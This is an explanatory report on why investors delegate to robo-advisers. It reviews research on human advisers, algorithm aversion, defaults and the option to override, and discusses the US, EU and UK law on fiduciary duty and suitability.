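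In meeting records, clients of high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year in meetings, compared with 115 for other clients. Most of the extra time came from meetings that the adviser arranged beyond the regular check-ins the company required. When markets fell, however, clients of low-retention advisers spent more time in meetings than clients of high-retention advisers. Greig and colleagues conclude that reassurance works best before clients need it. But the high-retention advisers may also have been clearer or more likeable, so the study does not show that any adviser could get the same result by adding 18 minutes of meetings a year.

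Clients of low-retention advisers also spent more time on the website, 467 minutes a year against 401 for clients of high-retention advisers. A human adviser who is good at keeping clients may therefore not improve oversight of the program. Less checking does no harm when the program works well, but the high-retention advisers had almost no influence over the portfolio and were not a substitute for checking it.

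More than 95% of the clients who left gave a reason. The most common, at 29%, was that they wanted to manage their own money. Another 8% had moved their assets to another company, and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Clients who left low-retention advisers more often said they wanted to take back control or disagreed with the method, while those who left high-retention advisers more often cited cost and performance. People do not always give their true reasons, but these clients' behaviour fits their answers. Those leaving low-retention advisers were 50% more likely to keep a self-managed account at Vanguard, so they were rejecting the service rather than the company.

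### Confidence in returns or comfort from a person

An adviser could keep clients by convincing them that the program will perform well, or by making the service pleasant to use whatever the returns. Greig and colleagues built a model to separate these effects. In the model, a client decides each month whether to stay. The benefits of staying are the extra return the client expects from the program and a fixed amount of comfort, which represents everything about the service that does not depend on returns.

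The client starts with an estimate of the extra return and revises it as results arrive. In the first month the rule is:

new estimate = old estimate + (actual extra return − old estimate) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* measures the client's initial confidence as a number of months of past results. A client moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result if *n* = 9 and a hundredth of the way if *n* = 99.

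The researchers chose the values that best reproduced the survival curves for the first 15 months. The rate at which clients leave regardless of returns indicates how much comfort the service provides, and the increase in departures after losses indicates how confident clients are. The estimate of *n* was about 235 months, or 20 years of results, for high-retention advisers and about 140 months, or 12 years, for low-retention advisers.

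In the model, all clients begin by expecting an extra return of 0.21% a month. If the first month falls five percentage points short of that, clients with a high-retention adviser lower their estimate to about 0.19% and the others to about 0.17%. Both groups still expect the program to beat their own investing, but the second is closer to leaving.

High-retention advisers also provided more comfort, worth as much to the client as an extra return of 0.3% a year, which happens to match the service's fee. In the model, moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser is worth a one-off payment of 9.6% of the client's initial wealth. The extra comfort alone would be worth 8.9%, and the extra confidence alone 0.4%. If the model is right, advisers help mainly by making clients feel looked after, and much less by persuading them that the program works.

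That conclusion depends on several assumptions. In the model, "comfort" covers anything that keeps a client for reasons other than returns, including help with taxes and estate planning. The model also assumes that every client starts with the same, accurate idea of the average return, so an adviser who made clients too optimistic would appear to be providing comfort.

The idea that clients learn from returns also fits the data imperfectly. If clients learn this way, long-standing clients should rely less on their adviser after a bad month than newer clients do, since they have seen more results. The introduction to the 2025 paper reports that advisers mattered more for newer clients, but in the paper's estimates, the extra protection that high-retention advisers gave after a bad month was 0.19 percentage points for long-standing clients and 0.12 for newer ones.

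The researchers have also changed how they interpret the results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) treated the adviser as a remedy for people's discomfort with software, which psychologists have often found in experiments. The 2025 version allows for that reading but also suggests that clients may simply enjoy having someone look after them. Its estimates fit algorithm aversion less well, because even clients with low-retention advisers were, on balance, comfortable in the service. People who strongly dislike algorithms had probably not joined. Greig and colleagues also accept that good advisers may help just as much when people, not programs, choose the investments. If so, the results show that clients value good advisers, but not that software makes advisers more necessary.

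### Clients with no adviser at all

Neither Vanguard study includes a group that joined without talking to a person. In the 2023 draft, Greig and colleagues said they would have liked to give clients identical portfolios and randomly assign them to a program or a traditional adviser. Instead, they treated clients with low-retention advisers as the closer match to the program. But those clients still spent nearly two hours a year with a person. The comparison measures the difference between better and weaker advisers, so it can't be used to estimate how many clients would leave if they had no adviser.

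A smaller experiment did include advice from AI alone. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give customers either AI advice or AI advice on which a human banker had the final say. Customers followed the advice more often when the banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and the banker did not make the advice worse. According to HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, the field experiment involved 137 customers deciding about personal loans.

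This is better evidence that people respond to human involvement in the advice itself, but it concerns separate decisions by a small group. Each customer still made the final choice, and none gave a program standing authority over their savings. People can also follow a machine's advice without human support. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that people responded substantially to a single recommendation from a general-purpose AI.

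*The case for the human element in advice* (Nath, 2023) supports this view with a Vanguard survey of more than 1,500 clients with advisers, in which 24% felt peace of mind when managing their own investments and 80% did with a human adviser. Vanguard also predicts, in *What AI can—and can't—replace in financial advice*, that clients will expect both AI and a human adviser. But everyone surveyed had already chosen to pay for an adviser, and the survey compared having an adviser with managing alone, not with using a program.

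Clients in the Vanguard studies also differ from many of the people who might delegate to software. They were 64 years old on average, had been with Vanguard for about 15 years and typically had around $400,000 there. Someone close to retirement may want to talk through a decision that a 30-year-old with $2,000 would make in a phone app. Wealthfront has attracted about 1.5 million clients without offering human advisers, so many people will delegate without one.

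The closest evidence on how much continuing contact matters comes from Vanguard's Level 1 clients. Most spoke to an adviser only around the time they joined, and 76% were still enrolled four years later. Even if the whole gap between them and the Level 3 clients came from human contact and none from wealth, a dedicated adviser would have kept about 14 more clients in every 100. The studies do not show how many Level 1 clients would have joined without that first conversation.

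## The view that defaults and the option to override decide it

Vanguard's Level 1 clients could stay enrolled by doing nothing, because a program with standing authority keeps trading until the client cancels. Those who stayed may have done so out of inertia as much as trust.

A third explanation of why people delegate builds on this and holds that how a firm presents the choice matters more than attitudes to machines. On this view, delegation depends mainly on the default, meaning the option that takes effect when a person makes no choice, and on whether the person can overrule the program. If this is right, surveys of trust in algorithms should be poor guides to what people do with their money. The same advice should also produce very different results depending on whether clients must act to accept it or to refuse it.

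### Do people dislike algorithms?

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a program even when it does at least as well as a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of it. In three, people played a business school admissions officer and used data such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how well real students had done. In the other two, people ranked US states by number of air passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

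Each participant then chose whether the model's predictions or a person's (usually their own) would determine a bonus of up to $10 in the laboratory and $1 online. In four of the studies, the researchers varied what people saw before choosing. Some saw the model's earlier predictions next to the true results, some saw a person's, and others saw both or neither.

The model was better than people in every study, with people's errors 15% to 29% larger than the model's on students and 90% to 97% larger on states. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it in all four studies that tested this. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's and a person's results, and the model had done better in 83% of cases. Even people who had seen the model do better chose it less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one study that gap could have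 been chance. The effect was sometimes modest. In the biggest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. They measured "weight on advice", the share of the distance from the first guess to the advice that a person moves. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, or 0.45.

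Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound off the correct answer. Half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were accurate, since the advice was an average of earlier guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. The gap was similar when people forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers who study decision-making to predict the dating result, and on average they forecast the opposite, that people would give more weight to human advice.

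The two sets of findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model when they had seen no results. Dietvorst's team also mostly compared the model with the participant's own judgement, while Logg's team mostly compared it with other people's. People tend to overrate their own judgement and give too little weight to anyone's advice, so they can reject a model out of self-confidence. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Self-confidence can't fully explain the rejections, though, because Dietvorst's participants also turned away from a model they had seen err when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

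Someone deciding whether to join a robo-adviser has usually seen little of its performance and so is more like the participants in Logg's study, while a client who has watched the account fall is more like those in Dietvorst's.

Unlike either of those teams, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019) let people hand over investments. Their experiment, reported in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, involved 550 members of the Swedish public and 408 finance professionals. Participants made 25 decisions about how to divide 100 kronor, about $11, among two or five assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. Depending on their group, members of the public could then replace their own choices with those of an investment algorithm, a professional whose pay depended on the client's result, or a professional on a fixed fee. One decision, picked at random, determined their pay.

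People delegated most often to the algorithm, then to the professional who shared the client's result, and least often to the professional paid a fixed fee. They also delegated more if they trusted the manager on offer or tended to blame others for bad outcomes, and less if they made good decisions themselves. The stakes were low, since nobody could end up with less than the 100 kronor they started with.

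The same experiment shows that a survey of trust can be a poor predictor of delegation. *Robo-advisers are easy to blame*, a former wealth manager's summary of the 2019 version on Klement on Investing, reports that participants said they trusted algorithms less than finance professionals but delegated to algorithms more. He guesses that people find a machine easier to blame. Within each group, people who trusted the manager more were still more likely to delegate, so trust helped to explain who delegated even though ranking the managers by trust gave the wrong order.

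### A small right to adjust

If people abandon a model because they expect it to make mistakes that they can't correct, letting them correct it should make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by asking 288 people to predict students' results in a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. The researchers told everyone that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule ten of the twenty forecasts.

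The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make barely mattered. In a second study of 816 people online, with bonuses of up to 50 cents, 47% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust the forecasts by ten, five or two percentiles, the share was 71%, 71% and 68%. Two percentiles is small compared with the model's typical error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some control without needing much.

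The effect also lasted after people had seen results. In a third study, more than 80% of participants kept using the model in some form after learning how far off their first ten forecasts were. Of those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round, 30% accepted it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not.

The option to override also makes people more willing to rely on human forecasts. In a further study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people another person's forecasts and others a model's. Letting people adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised the share who accepted the human's from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%. People dislike committing themselves in advance to anyone's judgement, whether a person's or a machine's.

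Some robo-advisers, such as E-Trade's, already let clients make limited adjustments to their portfolios. The experiments suggest that this could attract people who would refuse a fixed portfolio, but participants were making forecasts about strangers with a few dollars at stake, so the result may not hold when people invest their own savings.

### Savers who must approve each change

In August 2017, the French asset manager Amundi introduced a robo-adviser into workplace savings plans, where employees invest part of their pay in funds that the employer has picked. Employees answer questions about their circumstances, and the program proposes a portfolio from the same funds. If the employee accepts, the program makes the switch. If the portfolio later drifts too far from its target, the program emails the employee and changes nothing unless the employee logs in and agrees.

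Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied the service in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, using records from Amundi, where Brière works. By November 2018, 646,884 employees had access to the service and 189,918 had begun the process by signing an agreement to take advice. Only about 14,600 subscribed, or 2.3% of those with access and fewer than 8% of those who began.

Employees kept complete control, yet very few signed up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the option to override decides whether people delegate. Most of the German bank's clients also didn't join, although they could change the program's suggestions. Defenders of the view can reply that French employees had to pay for the service, and that even fewer might have joined a program that could act without their approval each time. Bianchi and Brière say they can't test this with their data, because Amundi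 did not offer a fully automatic version.

Control had more effect on what subscribers did after joining. They logged in about 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of about one login, and the increase lasted beyond the first month. At Vanguard, where the program had standing authority, clients eventually logged in less than before. Having to approve trades probably explains some of the difference, although the Vanguard clients were older and the French data on logins end in November 2018.

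The alerts went out in 8.6% of the months after a client joined. Subscribers rebalanced after about 44% of alerts, compared with a baseline rate of 10% among people who had begun the process but not subscribed. When subscribers rebalanced, they followed the program's suggestion in about 85% of cases. If the same share applies after an alert, they carried out the recommendation a little over a third of the time. In the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, the share who rebalanced after an alert was 22.5%, compared with 48% in other periods.

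Even so, ignoring the program cost the average subscriber very little. Bianchi and Brière calculated what each subscriber would have earned if the program had rebalanced automatically after every alert. Between September 2017 and June 2021, subscribers gained 12.61%, compared with 12.85% under automatic rebalancing. The paper gives the annual difference as 0.054% in one place and 0.025% in another. On the average balance of about €34,800, that is between €9 and €19 a year. The effect varied widely, though. The worst-affected 1% of subscribers lost at least 4.1% a year by keeping control, while the luckiest 1% gained 8.7% or more.

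The subscribers earned much more than a comparison group that had turned the service down, which gained only 7.03% even though its portfolios were already close to what the program recommended. The difference suggests that the alerts helped, though subscribers chose to join and may have been about to change their habits anyway. An earlier version, *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (Brière and Bianchi, 2022), reports that no subscriber had ended the service by November 2018. They had little reason to leave, since the program could do nothing without their agreement.

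D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a similar arrangement at an Indian brokerage, where a program proposed trades in individual shares and investors had to approve them. According to Bianchi and Brière's summary, investors with few holdings ended up with more shares and benefited, while already well-diversified investors did not. Investors also logged in more after adopting the tool, as the French savers did.

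Advice can also fail because hardly anyone acts on it. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) worked with a large German brokerage that offered about 8,000 customers free, unbiased advice from a program, and only about 5% accepted. The customers who most needed the advice were least likely to accept it, and those who accepted it hardly followed it, as Brière and Bianchi note. The few who did follow it ended up with better portfolios. Neither fees nor a lack of good recommendations could have kept customers away, but the low take-up alone can't show whether they distrusted the advice or simply didn't bother.

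### Advice carried out by default

To separate the effect of advice from the effect of the default, an experiment has to give people the same recommendation and change only what happens if they do nothing. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer did this in a ten-week experiment in Britain in 2022, reported in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (2026). They invited 1,000 people, of whom 742 completed sign-up and began investing. Each started with £50, and the researchers paid 100 of them, drawn at random, whatever their portfolio was worth at the end.

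One group invested alone. A second group received a recommendation every week and had to carry it out themselves. For a third group, the program carried out the same recommendation unless the person overruled it. The researchers based the recommendations on each person's earlier choice among five lotteries, which ranged from a sure 95 pence to an even chance of 5 pence or about £2.08.

The market was designed to be difficult. Asset A, a stand-in for cash during inflation, lost 10% every week. Assets B and C each turned £100 into £280 in one of three equally likely outcomes and into £10 in the other two. They never did well together, so £100 split equally between them became £145 in two outcomes and £10 in the third, an average of £100. Asset D turned £100 into £120, £120 or £36, which was worse in every case than the £123, £123 or £42 from a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C. One participant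 nevertheless wrote to the researchers that D was "clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that the program would have to be overruled.

| | No advice | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Rebalanced in the right direction, average week | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Share of money in the trap asset | 14% | 6% | 5% |
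| Visited the site in week 10 | 36% | 42% | 56% |
| Average loss from poor choices, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The default had its largest effect on holding cash, but the design of the experiment exaggerates that result. The first two groups began with all their money in the cash-like asset, A, so anyone who never acted stayed there. Cash was also close to the right choice for many people. From the fourth week, the program recommended that the most cautious participants keep 93% of their money in A, so a cautious person who held 100% was making only a small mistake.

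The last row of the table allows for this by converting each portfolio into the guaranteed sum that a person with the measured attitude to risk would value equally. On that basis, advice alone cut the average loss by £4.63, about three-fifths of the total gain, and carrying the advice out by default cut it by a further £2.82. Advice was also enough to keep people out of the trap asset, and the default added almost nothing there. The default made much more difference to rebalancing, which takes a decision every week, whereas avoiding the trap takes only one.

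These figures assume that the program correctly estimated what each person wanted, though it based its estimate of their attitude to risk on one small lottery choice. Anyone who always followed the program had a loss of zero by definition, and someone who overruled it for a good reason would count as having made a mistake.

People whose portfolios ran automatically by default still paid attention, visiting the site more often than those who had to act for themselves. About two-thirds of them came to check or confirm what the program had done, and the rest came to change it. In the week after every asset lost money, they departed further from the program's recommendations, while the group that received only advice showed no clear reaction of that kind. This resembles the pattern in Dietvorst's experiments, although losses on every asset do not necessarily mean the program made an error.

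The default appears to matter much less when a person decides whether to join. Before people signed up, Lambrecht and colleagues told them which arrangement they would have, but told the first group nothing about a program. The shares who gave an email address to take part were 80%, 81% and 79%. Neither the offer of advice nor the promise that a program would do the work attracted more people. The experiment therefore supports the view that defaults shape what happens to money after people join, but not the idea that they bring people in.

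Automatic action mattered more in this experiment than in France, where approving each change cost savers almost nothing on average. The French subscribers had chosen the service, received an email only when their portfolio had drifted a long way, and could let the program make the trade once they agreed. Asset values also swung far more in the experiment. £30 in asset B could become £84 or £3 within a week, so a portfolio that nobody adjusted soon held the wrong mix of assets. Ordinary savings in diversified funds behave more like the French case.

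### Workers who never made a choice

People in the experiment chose to take part, but many American workers have their retirement savings invested without making any choice. Their employer's plan puts the money in target-date funds by default. Like a robo-adviser, a target-date fund makes investment decisions without the investor approving each one, but it follows a schedule based on little besides the worker's age, and far more people have one.

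Before 2006, employers who invested workers' contributions without instructions risked liability for losses, and many picked cash-like funds to be safe. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 reduced that risk by treating workers who make no choice as having exercised control over the investment, provided that the employer gives proper notice and puts the money in a type of default that the Labor Department approves. The department's 2007 list included target-date funds, funds that hold a fixed balance of stocks and bonds, and professionally managed accounts, which can work much like a robo-adviser. It allowed cash-like funds for new contributions only during a short initial period. The employer must still choose and monitor the default carefully, and workers must be free to move their money.

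Target-date funds held roughly $4 trillion at the end of 2024, more than five times Morningstar's highest estimate for American robo-advisers that year. In the workplace plans that Vanguard runs, more than half of savers have had their whole account in a single target-date fund in recent years. Some of them picked the fund themselves, so these figures overstate the effect of defaults alone. Even so, that share is far higher than the 2.3% of French employees who signed up for a robo-adviser through their workplace savings plan. French employees who left their investments as they were went without the robo-adviser, while American savers who did the same let the fund decide.

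Madrian and Shea (2001) had already found that this effect can be strong. They studied a large American company that began to enrol new workers in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation rose sharply, and a substantial share of the workers kept both the contribution rate and the cash-like fund that the company had picked. Few employees hired before the change had chosen that combination. Inertia can therefore keep people in a poor fund as well as a sensible one. Economists still disagree about how much automatic enrolment achieves in the long run, and Bianchi and Brière cite both Madrian and Shea and a more sceptical paper by Choukhmane (2019).

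### Is accepting a default a decision to delegate?

The law treats a worker who stays in a default as having delegated, at least for the purpose of settling who bears a loss. There is a reasonable case for this view. The worker receives notice, can leave without much trouble, and stays for years in an arrangement that makes decisions for them. Robo-adviser clients also do nothing for years, and few people would doubt that they have delegated.

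Robo-adviser clients took a deliberate step at the start, unlike the workers Madrian and Shea studied. The default made more difference to what those workers ended up with than it should have if they had been following their own preferences. In the ten-week experiment, about a quarter of participants held only cash when they had to carry out the advice themselves, and almost none did when the program acted. For that quarter, the outcome depended on the default, so we can infer little from it about whether they trusted the program. The surveys in which people don't know what fees they pay or which trades their account allows also suggest that many people who stay have not considered whether to leave.

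Counting defaulted workers therefore makes sense when measuring how much money runs on automatic rules, but not when measuring how willing people are to trust those rules. The same applies to users whose AI agents trade without asking because they never changed the approval setting.

The employer decided to delegate the workers' money when it chose the fund, and after 2006 it could do so with much less fear that workers would sue over losses.

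## The view that people delegate when the law holds someone responsible

The fourth explanation is that people let a program trade with their money because a firm is legally responsible for what the program does. Lighter liability made employers more willing to delegate, but this explanation predicts that it would make savers less willing.

State regulators in Massachusetts reasoned in a 2016 policy statement that clients who let an adviser act for them become vulnerable to that adviser, so the law imposes duties on the adviser. The statement appears in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's collection of documents on robo-advice. This reasoning fits robo-advisers, whose clients soon stop watching closely, as Vanguard's did. If these duties also explain why people sign up, clients should have at least a rough idea of what the firm owes them, and sign-ups should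 rise or fall when the protection changes.

### What the duty requires of a program

The main federal law on investment advice is the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as Ji noted in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries* (2017). It regulates the firm, not the software. A firm that gives investment advice for pay must generally register with the states or with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It registers by filing a public form that describes its services, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary record. Clients can join without the SEC first checking whether the firm's program invests well.

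The fiduciary duty comes from a section of the Act that forbids advisers to defraud their clients. In 1963 the Supreme Court read that section as creating a fiduciary standard, which lawyers divide into duties of loyalty and care. *The Evolution of Advice* (2016), a Morgan Lewis paper defending robo-advisers, defines loyalty as putting the client's interests ahead of the firm's, and care as acting with the competence and diligence that a fiduciary would normally use in similar circumstances.

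The duty of loyalty works largely through disclosure. Suppose a program puts half of a $10,000 account into a fund that the firm runs, which charges 0.25% a year, when a nearly identical fund elsewhere charges 0.05%. The client pays an extra $10 a year. The Act doesn't forbid the arrangement, but the firm must explain the conflict clearly enough for the client to understand it and agree.

The duty of care includes suitability, so an adviser needs reasonable grounds to think the advice fits the client's finances and goals. The Act doesn't list the questions an adviser must ask. In 1994 the SEC proposed a rule that would have required advisers to ask about each client's financial situation, experience and objectives. It never adopted the rule, but its staff have treated the proposal as describing what the law already required. How much an adviser must ask depends on the service. The SEC thought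 a comprehensive financial plan might require asking about a client's debts, marital status and insurance policies, and Morgan Lewis inferred that advice on saving for a single goal requires less information.

A robo-adviser may have only the questionnaire to go on, so it may not be able to ask about an odd answer as a human adviser can. Suppose a client needs her money in two years to buy a house but picks the highest tolerance for risk. A program that averages the two answers might put 70% of her money in stocks. If stocks then fell by 30% and bonds stayed flat, she would lose 21% of her deposit. The SEC's staff have suggested that programs warn clients about inconsistent answers or flag the answers for a person to review.

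The duty covers the quality of the advice, so the firm owes the client nothing if a suitable portfolio falls with the market. Clients also have limited power to enforce the Advisers Act themselves, so under the Act a robo-adviser answers mostly to the SEC. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid, but not to claim damages for breach of the duty. They can still bring claims under state law, often before arbitrators instead of a court.

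### Whether software can be a fiduciary

The lawyer Melanie Fein started the argument in June 2015 with *Robo-Advisors: A Closer Look*, a paper for the asset manager Federated Investors. Fein (2015) read the customer agreements or brochures of three leading robo-advisers. One firm required clients to accept a 140-page online document, which she doubted most people read. One clause made the client responsible for deciding whether the investments were in the client's best interests. She concluded that the services did not give personal advice, meet a high standard of care or act in the client's best interest.

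Fein judged the three services by the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model state law for trustees. Under the act, a trustee must consider the beneficiary's other resources, taxes and need for cash, and make a reasonable effort to verify the facts. None of the services did all of this. They relied on what clients typed in and ignored money held elsewhere unless the program asked about it.

In April 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division announced that fully automated advisers "may be inherently unable" to carry out the fiduciary duty of a state-registered adviser. Its objections, similar to Fein's, were that the programs rarely asked about outside assets, left clients to report changes in their lives, and could not detect whether a user was a child or had failing judgement. The division accepted that a contract could narrow the relationship, but would not let a firm use one to remove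 the core fiduciary duty.

The statement was milder than its best-known phrase suggests. In its footnotes, the division conceded that nothing in the law prevents an online adviser from complying, that human contact doesn't guarantee compliance, and that traditional advisers sometimes also make clients responsible for updates. The division promised to judge each firm case by case. The statement did not apply to firms registered with the SEC, which included most of the popular robo-advisers. In a second statement, in July 2016, the division told state-registered human advisers who used another company's robo-adviser to explain what they added for their fee and, where it was true, that clients could go to the program directly.

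In a reply published in October 2016, Morgan Lewis argued that Fein had applied the wrong standard, because the prudent investor rule is a default for trustees that the terms of a trust can change. Human advisers also limit what they do. Some write a financial plan once and never update it, and others manage only part of a client's money. The firm said the critics had assumed, without data, that human advisers always provide a full service. It also argued that robo-advisers have fewer conflicts of interest, since no salesperson earns more by recommending a particular product.

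Fein's reading of the contracts is more convincing than the conclusion she drew from it. She wrote that one agreement "all but disclaims" any fiduciary duty, yet the passage she quoted keeps the firm liable for negligence and preserves the client's rights under securities law. Another agreement made clients cover some of the firm's losses, but not those from the firm's own breach of fiduciary duty. These contracts narrowed the service, but the firms still owed a duty for the service they did provide. Morgan Lewis's reply is weak on consent, because clients can agree to a narrow service only if they understand that it is narrow, and neither side had asked clients what they understood.

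In February 2017, the SEC published staff guidance for firms and a bulletin for investors (SEC, 2017). The staff treated robo-advisers as ordinary advisers under the 1940 Act and suggested how to meet the existing duty. They suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, what it assumes, that it might rebalance without regard to market conditions, and when people would step in to halt trading. They also suggested showing the key facts before sign-up, and warned firms not to imply that a program provides a full financial plan if it ignores taxes or debts. Finally, they advised firms to test their code before and after introducing it and to tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

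These were suggestions and created no new rights for clients. In June 2019 the SEC issued a formal interpretation covering all advisers, which it was still citing in 2024. Under it, a firm and its client can shape the duty by agreement, but the client cannot waive it entirely. This is close to Morgan Lewis's position on the scope of the service and to the Massachusetts position on disclaimers. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Policy Statements* page still lists both 2016 documents.

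Fein kept up her criticism, but her argument changed. According to Financial Planning's *Fiduciary fail*, by 2017 she accepted that robo-advisers are fiduciaries in the sense that they register and owe clients loyalty, but denied that this ensures advice in each customer's best interest. NAPA, a trade group for retirement plan advisers, reported that she wanted only firms that meet the prudent investor standard to be allowed to advertise "best interest fiduciary advice". By then the dispute was less about whether the law applied than about whether the word "fiduciary" leads clients to expect more than they get.

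### Small firms that exist only online

Large robo-advisers register with the SEC because of their size. Small advisers normally register with the states, under a system Congress created in 1996. The dividing line was $25 million under management, and Congress raised it to $100 million for most firms in 2010. A new online adviser could get clients from any state and might have had to register in all of them, so in 2002 the SEC created the internet adviser exemption, which let such firms register federally whatever their size.

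The SEC expected at most about 20 firms to use its exemption for internet advisers. Wealthfront registered with the SEC in 2008 and Betterment in 2009, and the number of advisers relying only on the exemption grew from about 107 in 2015 to 261 in June 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024). Those 261 firms managed only $1.09 billion, an average of about $4 million each. Some had no working website, and SEC examiners had found many firms using the exemption without qualifying for it.

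The SEC (2024) tightened the conditions in March 2024. A firm using the exemption must always have a working website or app that advises more than one client, apart from brief outages. Firms used to be allowed to advise up to 14 clients a year by other means, but now they can't advise any that way. The firm's software must generate the advice from information that clients enter. Employees can explain how the algorithm works or help with a login, but they can't adjust a client's portfolio or give an opinion on it.

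Firms had to comply by March 31, 2025, and those that no longer qualified had until the end of June to withdraw. PolicyRisk reported that in 2026 the SEC listed registrants that still appeared ineligible and announced that it could cancel their registrations at any time after May 11. Oddly, under the amended rule, which is in force, a small online firm that adds a human adviser loses this route to federal registration, while a large firm can add as many as it likes.

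### Rules for retirement money

Workplace retirement plans fall under a stricter law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). It requires those in charge of a plan's money to act prudently and loyally, and bans many payments that create conflicts of interest unless an exemption applies. Fein found in 2015 that leading robo-advisers refused accounts under ERISA, although they accepted individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people hold outside an employer's plan. The firms presumably refused ERISA accounts because of the cost and the risk of lawsuits, but they could have accepted them and advertised the stricter duty if they had thought it attracted clients.

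The Labor Department has tried twice to widen the group of people who count as fiduciaries when they advise on retirement money. Its 2016 rule expressly covered robo-advisers, but only those with a level fee, meaning one that does not depend on which investments they recommend, could use a simplified exemption. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018. The department tried again in 2024, and insurance industry groups sued in two Texas cases, which are identified on the department's *Retirement Security Rule* page. The courts suspended the rule in July 2024 and threw it out in March 2026.

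On March 18, 2026, the Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from its regulations and restored a five-part test from 1975, with no current plans for another attempt. Under that test, a person who gives advice for a fee is a fiduciary only if the advice concerns investments, is given on a regular basis, rests on a mutual understanding, serves as a primary basis for decisions, and reflects the plan's particular needs. The department also restored earlier versions of its exemptions (Groom Law Group, *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation*). The main one, from 2020, does not cover advice that a website generates with no personal contact.

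A firm might advise a worker, once, to move $80,000 from an employer's plan into an IRA that its robo-adviser will manage for 0.25%, or $200, a year. A single recommendation is usually not advice "on a regular basis", so the firm may owe no ERISA duty for it. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* notes that brokers and insurers now rely largely on the five-part test and a 2005 opinion on such transfers. A firm registered under the Advisers Act still owes its ordinary duty when it recommends the move, and once it has standing authority over the IRA, it is a fiduciary under separate wording in the tax code. The 2026 change therefore weakened protection mainly when a saver is deciding whether to delegate.

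### A rule on conflicts that the SEC abandoned

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, its term for software that predicts or steers what investors do. An app might learn which notifications make a client trade more often, or move savings into the product that earns the firm the most. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal aimed to stop firms using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. It would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise these conflicts of interest, whereas the existing duty often lets them disclose a conflict and obtain consent.

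The rule never took effect. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals, and the agency would have to publish a new proposal to return to the subject, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). Disclosure is also likely to change. In July 2026 the agency proposed letting advisers deliver required documents electronically without first getting the client's consent, according to Patel's *A Digital Turn* (2026).

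### Suitability in Europe and Britain

European Union law is more specific about what a firm must ask. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services since 2018, a firm that gives personal advice or manages a portfolio must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. Where relevant, that includes regular income, assets, property and financial commitments, as well as the ability to bear losses. A firm that doesn't get the necessary information must not make a recommendation. Massachusetts and Morgan Lewis disagreed about whether a robo-adviser could exclude a client's outside assets by agreement, and the EU rules give a firm much less room to do so.

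The EU also addressed automation directly, in a regulation that accompanies MiFID II. It makes the firm responsible for the suitability assessment and specifies that using an electronic system does not reduce that responsibility. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, tells firms to explain how far people are involved, check clients' answers for contradictions, and be able to suspend the service if they detect an error in the algorithm. Much of this guidance resembles the SEC staff's 2017 advice, but national regulators in the EU expect firms to follow the European guidance or explain how they comply in another way.

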